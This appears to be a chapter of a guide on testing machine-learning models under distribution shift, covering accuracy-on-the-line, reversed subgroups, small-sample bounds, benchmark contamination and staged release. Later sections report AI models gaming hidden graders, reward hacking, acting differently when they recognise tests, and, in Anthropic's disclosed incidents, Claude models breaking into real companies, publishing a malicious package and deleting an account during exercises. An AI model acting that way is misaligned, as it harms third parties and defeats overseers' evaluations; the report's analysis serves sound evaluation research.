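The best model on the original test is still the best in the new condition, but a hospital that bought it expecting one error in 100 cases would get about one in 19. Estimating a and b requires labelled cases from the new condition, so the line doesn't remove the need for a shifted test.

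Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model of the data. The two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. When the data have many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to θ, so the push hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. All the classifiers therefore fall close to the same line, which has slope α/γ.

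This explanation holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Swapping the colours of the red 1s and green 7s violates that condition because it reverses the feature the colour model relies on. The researchers make a similar point about shifts chosen by someone who knows the models.

They also found exceptions. On the tumour images from WILDS, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged ten training runs of each model. R² fell to 0.44 when they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, but it was 0.93 for noise with the same statistical pattern as the photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the line can also slope downwards. This happened with coloured digits when some training labels were wrong and the networks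 had fitted the wrong labels too. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, the line sloped upwards as usual.

Even a very good fit may not help a developer choose between models with similar scores. R² is high because the lines are fitted to models of widely varying quality. Suppose the models' transformed accuracies in the new condition have a standard deviation of 1, and their distances from the line have a standard deviation of 0.1. R² is then 0.99. But a model predicted to score 90% will typically land nearly two points above or below that, which is enough to reorder several candidates within a point of each other on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues' retrained networks were an extreme case, with almost identical held-out scores and very different scores on pixelated images.

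### Subsets where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that an average over all the shifted cases can hide large groups of cases in which the models with the highest held-out scores often do worse. Many researchers had taken the upward line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, because if models gained held-out accuracy by using shortcuts, the highest-scoring models should often do worse in new conditions.

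Suppose model A has a higher held-out score than model B, and both are tested on 1,000 patients at a new hospital. In one group of 700 patients, A is right for 80% and B for 82%. Among the other 300, A is right for 90% and B for 60%. A is more accurate overall, at 83% to 75.4%, but less accurate in the group that makes up 70% of the patients.

To look for such groups in chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. They tested the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution, and recorded which models got each one right. Their program, OODSelect, then searched these X-rays for a subset of a given size with the lowest possible correlation between the models' accuracy on the subset and their held-out accuracy. It gave each X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and repeatedly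 adjusted the weights to lower the correlation, with a penalty for straying from the required size. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, another 20% to help choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

Across all the X-rays, the correlation was 0.85. In a subset of 30,000 it was −0.99, and in a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total, it was still −0.46. (One of the paper's figures gives −0.60 for the same subset.) The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the researchers' standard for a reversed line. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models can't determine the result.

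| Shifted test set | Reversed subset | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
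| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Writing for MIT, where the researchers work, Jarvis (2026) reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The paper's own evidence is somewhat weaker. A correlation of −0.46 means that better models tended to do worse on those patients, but it doesn't show that the top model came last. The training data also came from four collections, not one hospital. The practical danger is the same, though, because a hospital that picked the model with the best average could easily have picked a poor one for most of its patients.

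### What the selection proves

Finding a subset of cases where the models' ranking reverses proves little by itself. If model A is right on 90% of cases and model B on 80%, and their errors are independent, B will be right and A wrong on 8% of cases. Anyone could select those cases and report that B scores 100% and A scores 0%.

Salaudeen and colleagues' result is stronger than this because the reversal also appeared in models that the search hadn't used, so chance errors by particular models can't explain it. Random subsets of more than a few thousand X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.85. The X-rays that models most often got wrong never gave a correlation below −0.44, so the search wasn't simply collecting the hardest cases. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the final check used different families of network.

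The procedure doesn't identify the cause of the reversals. The researchers attribute them to shortcuts, but a consistent difference in labelling could have the same effect. If radiologists at the new hospital record a faint scar as abnormal and those at the training hospitals don't, the models that learned the training labels best will misclassify these X-rays most often. The X-ray subset differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race, in the medical devices visible in the images and in one type of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs). Those differences suggest where to look for a shortcut, but don't show that the models used one.

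The evidence is also stronger for some datasets than others. For the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation within the subset is positive, which suggests that a few extreme models produced the negative figure in the previous column. The X-rays and online comments are more convincing because both measures are negative and the subsets are large.

A hospital can't use the method as an early warning because it requires hundreds of trained models and the right answer for every case from the new place. The researchers also tried selecting the cases least like the training data, which doesn't require the answers, but this failed to find the reversed subsets. It is more practical for a hospital to compare candidate models within groups it already records. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions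 or an enlarged central chest.

### What a clean test rules out

Splitting the results into groups leaves fewer cases in each, so a perfect score in one group may be weak evidence. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can rule out failure rates above 1%, but not a rate of 0.9%. Hoeffding's inequality is more conservative and gives a margin of about eight percentage points for the same 300 trials.

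Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that a trial didn't observe. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a developer who finds one failure needs about 475 trials to rule out failure rates above 1%.

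A small test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. With 1,000 trials, the developer can allow up to four failures and still rule out rates above 1%, and the same model passes 95% of the time. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such claims as a formal test of whether the true rate is below a threshold fixed beforehand, and calculate how often a test of a given size will succeed.

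When failures are very rare, a test that finds none hardly changes the odds between two possible failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A test of 520 cases would find no failures 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so finding none reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would cut those odds by a factor of about 14.

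These bounds apply only to the mixture of conditions the test sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a system that turned written requirements into valid engineering models in all 604 test cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and language models, but this bound does not extend to arbitrary text.

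The bound is much weaker for conditions that are rare in the mixture. Suppose a camera system makes no mistakes on 300 random road images, of which three were taken at night. Its overall failure rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence. With only three night images, the exact upper bound on its failure rate at night is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. A system that missed more than half of all pedestrians at night could still produce this result.

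To rule out failure rates above 1% in each of nine conditions with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 300 trials without a failure in each, or 2,700 in total. If the model must pass in all nine before release, the risk of approving a model that exceeds the limit in at least one condition is at most 5%. If the developer instead approves the model for whichever conditions it passes, the risk of at least one wrong approval can be higher. A model slightly over the limit in all nine would have about a 37% chance of passing in at least one.

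Trials also have to be independent, so testing a model at ten hospitals gives only ten observations of how well it transfers. If it does well at all ten, it could still do badly at as many as 26% of similar hospitals.

### When a shifted test becomes a tuning set

These calculations assume that the test had no influence on the model. Developers can break this assumption more easily with a shifted test than with an ordinary one, because a few results can show them how the new conditions differ from those in the training data.

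*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. Models can often guess the answer without using the picture. For example, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a" is usually yes. To catch such guessing, the VQA-CP benchmark rearranges an existing dataset so that common answers to each type of question in the training set are uncommon in the test set, and vice versa.

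Once researchers knew this, they could improve their scores by making their models favour answers that were rare in training. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that did not use the pictures. It identified the type of question from the first few words, then picked an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to the answer's frequency in training. If 90% of the training answers to a question type were yes and 90% of the test answers were no, the program would answer no 90% of the time and be right on 82% of the test questions. On the real benchmark, it got 83% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 73% for the best published method in the comparison, and 49% of the number questions, compared with 31%. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, which had many possible answers.

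Few researchers had set out to cheat in this way, but VQA-CP had no official tuning set, so almost all of them used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues show how this can inflate the score of a more ordinary method, which penalizes a network for answering correctly when it sees the wrong picture. They chose the strength of the penalty by the overall test score, which rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, higher than that of any published method in their comparison. Nearly all the gain came from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on the others rose only from 43.95% to 44.20%.

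The same network's accuracy on familiar questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Other researchers would probably have missed this drop, because they usually measured accuracy on familiar questions by retraining the method on the original dataset, where opposite answers were about equally common. After retraining, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than three points. Teney and colleagues recommend testing one trained model on both familiar and shifted data instead. They also want benchmarks to cover several kinds and degrees of shift, so that a trick that works for one is likely to fail on another.

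The review by Liao and colleagues found that reusing ordinary benchmarks seems to have done little damage, but this is weak evidence that reusing shifted tests is safe. The best settings for the training source are also close to the best for an ordinary test, but they can be very different from the best for a shifted test, so choosing by the shifted test's score can change the model a great deal. On some questions in the VQA-CP test, just learning whether "yes" is common or rare in the test raised scores by tens of points.

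A post on the forum LessWrong, *The true “test” dataset for a generalised task*, argues that a shifted test set is therefore single-use or close to it, and that developers should keep several in reserve. This is good advice when data are plentiful, but the pneumonia company may have X-rays from only two rural hospitals. It could use one hospital's X-rays for tuning and save the other's for a single final test. If the model fails, the company can study the errors and fix them, but passing a second test on the same X-rays would be weaker evidence. It could keep those X-rays to check that later versions don't repeat the old errors, and collect new ones to support a new accuracy claim.

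### Setting the pass mark in advance

Developers can set the pass mark as an absolute floor, a maximum drop from the held-out score, or a comparison with the method already in use. They need to choose before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick a rule that the model had already met. The company's model that fell from 90% to 82% would fail a floor of 85% and a comparison with an existing method that scored 84%, but it would pass a rule that allowed a drop of up to ten points.

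An absolute floor makes sense when the users know how many errors they can tolerate. The lower confidence limit, not just the score, should meet the floor. If the model catches 180 of 200 rural pneumonia cases, its score is 90% and the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 86%. This result is enough to show that the model meets a floor of 85%, but not one of 90%. The company could then collect more cases, but it should have fixed the maximum number beforehand, because testing repeatedly until the model passes makes it more likely to pass by luck.

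A useless model can also pass if the minimum score covers only one kind of error. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes how the organisers of a brain-tumour competition first considered requiring that programs not mark healthy tissue as tumour. A program that always answered "no tumour" would have met this requirement. The pneumonia model would need one minimum for the share of pneumonia cases it catches and another for the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy.

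A limit on how far accuracy may drop in new conditions is easy to understand, but it can favour the worse model. A model that falls from 95% to 88% fails a five-point limit, while one that falls from 80% to 78% passes, although the first is more accurate in both conditions. A drop can also reflect an inflated starting score, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where the model had gained accuracy by recognising the hospital. The limit is more useful as a prompt to look for shortcuts than as the only condition for passing.

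Comparing a model with an existing method avoids having to decide in the abstract what error rate is acceptable, and it allows for conditions that are hard for any method. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, shows why a comparison can be necessary. If there had been no liver problems among its 1,250 patients, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems, so they planned a comparison group to help interpret a higher rate.

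Both methods should be tested on the same cases, because then the cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives that difference as (2q − 1)d, where d is the share of cases that exactly one method gets right and q is the share of those that the new method gets right. If exactly one method is right on 60 of 1,000 X-rays, and the new method is right on 40 of those 60, its accuracy is two percentage points higher. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur less than 1% of the time. If each method had been tested on a different 1,000 patients, and the new one had scored 90% and the old one 88%, that chance would be about 8%.

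A company may also accept a new model that is slightly less accurate but faster or cheaper, as long as it sets the largest acceptable loss beforehand. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can add up. Five updates that each lose two points would leave the model ten points worse even if each one passed. Setting a fixed minimum accuracy, or comparing every version with the original method, would catch this.

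## Testing general-purpose models and agents

The pneumonia company knows where its X-rays came from and what doctors will do with its model, so it can fill in a coverage table. Outsiders can't do this for a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT, which learns from much of the text on the internet. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on two leading models that Anthropic released in 2026, describes their training data and methods as undisclosed. Testers therefore can't list what the training data lack or be sure that a given test question is new to the model.

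They can't list the conditions of use either, because people use these models for almost anything. Some models work as agents, which carry out a task through a long series of actions with little supervision, so small error rates add up. If each of 1,000 actions has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, about 63% of runs will include at least one.

### Test questions in the training data

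Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. If the model wrote out another question from the same test in full, along with the reference answer, and neither was in the input, they counted that question as leaked.

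Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including a typing error in one of them, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

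The corrected score is a harsh lower limit, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions hadn't leaked, so it got about 97% of those right. Either it could have answered most of the test without the leak, or it had also memorised questions that it didn't write out.

Agents can memorise a test's marking scheme as well as its questions. In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out tasks on a computer, and hidden programs check the results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appear only in the hidden checks, which its predecessor never did. In a repeat of the audit, a version of the model was asked to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and it listed all four vocal ranges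 that the checks required, although the instructions gave none.

A musician could guess ordinary vocal ranges, so this match is weaker evidence than a word-for-word copy. But the model kept following a hidden rule even after the auditors edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as a guess.

Contamination can make a benchmark useless for comparing new models. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop relying on a popular set of programming tasks. *Seed-Regression*, citing OpenAI's findings, reports that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text of one task and its solution when given only the task's ID.

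### New and altered questions

Testers can avoid questions that have leaked into a model's training data by writing new ones after training ends. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes two benchmarks, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, that regularly add recently published questions and programming problems. Comparing a model's scores on older and newer material can also show whether memorising has raised its scores.

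Such comparisons don't always find an effect. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after their training as on older ones. However, some models had very few of these newer questions, and GPT-5.4 had only three. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of online discussions, also found no consistent advantage on older material. But it compared threads from 2008 to 2018 on one website with threads from early 2026 on another, so a difference in difficulty between the sites could have hidden the effect. Both studies tested whether models benefited from having read the source material, which probably helps less than having seen the test questions and answers.

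A model may score lower on a new test because it had memorised the old one or because the new one is harder. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on one set of programming tasks and zero on DeepSWE, a newer set. The article suggested that contamination might have raised the score on the older set, but DeepSWE is also harder.

Altering known tasks gives a closer comparison. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, which could explain part of each drop. Running both versions on a model that had certainly never seen the originals would show how large that part is.

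### Humanity's First Exam

A model can also get a question right once and wrong the next time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

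The researchers kept an original question for the exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they used seven models to choose the variants in a similar way. They also required at least three out of four people to solve the original without tools. After further checks for ambiguity, fewer than half of the 315 candidate families remained.

They then gave 18 models six tries at each question. If a model is right on c of the six, its ordinary accuracy is c/6. The stricter score is the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right:

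C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One failure in six tries lowers this score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance of answering all four correctly on four tries each. The table shows the averages for the five best models and two others.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
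| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered only 86% correctly on all 16 tries. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, they would have answered only 61% correctly on all 16. The actual figure was higher because the failures were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

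Success on one question did not reliably predict success on a close variant. For each of the top 12 models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on every try. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Even a model that answers a question correctly on all six tries could have a failure rate of up to 39% on that question, at 95% confidence.

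The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because of how the researchers chose the questions. It also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants, but a person who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time.

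Models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people, but the models did it poorly. Testers therefore can't find a model's weak points just by imagining what would be difficult for a person.

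Another AI model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. More reasoning before answering did little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its 16-try score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Goal misgeneralisation is a related and more serious failure, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an aim its developers didn't intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that this can happen when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere.

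In the standard example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end, as *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts.

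As with the red ones and green sevens, the rules "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted the training data equally well. The agent would have passed a held-out test on new levels with the coin in its usual place.

In another game, agents collected keys to open chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them.

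A low score in a new setting could mean that the agent has the wrong goal or that it has lost its skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates these explanations by testing agents on levels where the intended goal and the suspected one agree, and on levels where they conflict. An agent with the wrong goal should do well when the goals agree, but when they conflict it should score badly by the intended goal and well by the suspected one. In the key game, no conflicting level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected some it could not use.

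This check is hard to apply to language models because nobody can list every goal that would fit their training. The agent that kept following a remembered rule after its task had changed is a close parallel, though it may have been relying on memory rather than pursuing a different goal. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside the finding that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave in many other areas.

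Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a more direct experiment. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high score without doing the task properly. They then gave it a simulated exercise that it could complete only by attacking an unrelated company. It attacked the company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

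A habit learned from flawed training tasks had carried over to a new and more harmful situation. Those tasks had rewarded cheating, so this isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralisation like CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agents still learned the wrong goal. It also involves what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers specify is a poor stand-in for what they want.

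### When a model recognises a test

A test can itself be an unusual condition, because testers' prompts often differ from real requests. A model that picks up the difference may behave differently when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and agent sessions came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROCs for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The paper also compared models within three companies' families, and the newest model did best in each.

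This resembles training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, as described earlier. The models' success shows that the tests differ noticeably from real use, whether or not a model ever acts on the difference. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores for real sessions, so some of the apparent difference came from how the researchers collected the records. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model may not distinguish tests from real use unless prompted to.

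Some models bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model does this in safety tests and in real use, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

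The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect on models' behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), however, cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. A safety test in which models behaved this way would give too favourable a score.

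Developers can make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real use, for example by deleting the last reply in a real conversation and having a new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated and real use of GPT-5.2 on three measures of test recognition. The simulated rates were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, while traditional tests had much higher rates. But real conversations include few of the high-stakes situations that worry safety testers most. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that companies probably don't yet use models for many high-stakes tasks, so a model could reasonably suspect that any example of one is a test.

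### Exercises connected to real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models caused real-world harm during what was supposed to be a simulation. An outside company had built these cybersecurity exercises, which asked a model to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Testers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

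Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it made its own task impossible and tried repeatedly to quit.

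The fourth model, which Anthropic uses only for research, broke into an outside system but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. That it stopped was partly luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents the company found. Anthropic initially attributed them mainly to operational failures and thought the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now describes their conduct as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards whatever would let them continue.

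Part of the evidence comes from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of information the original model had received during the incident, without its context. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps. It usually described what it saw as part of the simulation, and even took unusually realistic details as proof that the simulation was elaborate. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because only the original model had been instructed that it had no internet access.

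Anthropic also ran what amount to contrastive tests, restarting Mythos 5 partway through the incident with different signs of whether its surroundings were real. When it was restarted just before it committed to publishing the package, stronger signs that the surroundings were real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same share as with weaker signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon that route entirely, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

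Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real but usually said that it had permission to attack. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model continued to interact with the company's system (67% of runs, compared with 69% without the evidence). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the user cut it to zero. A test that varied only the signs of reality would have missed the information that most affected this model's behaviour.

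Anthropic didn't find a definite cause, but it suggests that training may have contributed. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Before release, Anthropic had compared two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had trained on extra tasks that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake, since later experiments showed that such tasks reduce biased reasoning.

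The pre-release tests had never included a task that had no permitted solution and also gave mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real. Anthropic has since built simulated exercises of this kind. In them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harm and nobody knows how often such situations occur.

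In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had correctly said that some or all of its surroundings were fake. The runs therefore can't show what the model would do if it believed everything was real. Developers still have good reason to count them as failures, because a model that harms only simulated targets is safe only if it can reliably tell them from real ones. The problem doesn't depend on a configuration error, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

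## Deciding on release and testing after it

After testing, a developer can release a model for every intended use, release it only for stated conditions, collect more data and retest, send some cases to a person, or refuse to release it. The choice depends on how well the model did in each condition and whether its users can recognise and avoid the conditions where it fails.

Suppose the pneumonia company decided in advance that its model must catch 85% of pneumonia cases, and that the one-sided 95% lower limit has to clear that mark. Its tests give these results:

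| Condition | Pneumonia cases caught | Lower limit | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City hospitals | 1,840 of 2,000 (92%) | 91% | Release |
| Rural hospitals, maker A's scanner | 176 of 200 (88%) | 84% | Collect more cases and retest |
| Rural hospitals, maker B's scanner | 120 of 200 (60%) | 54% | Send to a radiologist |
| Children | 5 of 6 (83%) | 42% | Send to a radiologist |

The model may well be good enough for maker A's scanner, but 200 cases are too few to show it. If the share caught stayed at 88%, the company would need about 320 cases for the lower limit to reach 85%.

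Image files normally record the patient's age and the scanner's maker, so software can send children's X-rays and maker B's scans straight to a radiologist. That is safer than a warning in the manual, which busy staff may forget. But if maker B's scanners produce most of the rural hospitals' X-rays, the model would read few of them, and the company should not sell it to those hospitals for now.

Refusing to release the model can also harm patients. If the rural hospitals' present method catches only 75% of pneumonia cases and the model would catch 84%, the hospitals will miss nine more of every 100 cases during the delay than they would have with the model.

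### Running silently beside the existing method

Before anyone relies on the model, a hospital can run it on live X-rays and record its answers without showing them to the doctors. Engineers call this shadow mode. It tests the model on the hospital's own patients, scanners and software, including differences from the training data that nobody thought to list. It also exposes inputs that staff record only after the outcome, because those inputs don't exist yet when the model runs.

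A silent run can take a long time. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day, 2% of which show pneumonia, needs 100 days to collect 200 cases, and those cases may all come from one season.

The right answers may also be missing for the cases that matter. If the model flags a patient whom the doctor sent home, nobody may ever find out who was right. Lenders similarly never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A hospital can ask a second radiologist to read every X-ray on which the model and the doctor disagreed, which is enough to compare the two. It also needs a second reading of a random sample of the other X-rays, because the doctor and the model may both have missed the same pneumonia.

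Doctors don't see a silent model's ranking, so a silent run doesn't test how they will react to it. The limitation is greater for a self-driving car, because the model's actions would have changed what happened next if it had been in control.

### Releasing in stages

The next step is to let doctors use the model at a few hospitals, with a radiologist still reading every X-ray the same day. If the results hold up, the company adds hospitals and reduces the extra checks. Choosing the first hospitals at random allows a fair comparison with those still waiting, because hospitals that volunteer to go first may have keener staff or better equipment than the others.

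The company should decide beforehand what would make it halt the release. Suppose it expects the model to miss 8% of pneumonia cases and will halt if the model misses 16 or more of the first 100. A model that performs as expected has less than a 1% chance of triggering the halt, while one that really misses 20% has about an 87% chance. The hospitals also have to keep their old method working so that they can return to it.

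Even a careful first stage can miss a condition that occurs once a year, or a slow change in users' behaviour. For example, doctors who check the model's ranking closely in the first month may stop checking it after six months.

### Detecting a shift in the incoming data

Once a model is in general use, the most direct check is to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. Because these can take months or years to arrive, developers also compare incoming cases with a reference sample from the time of testing.

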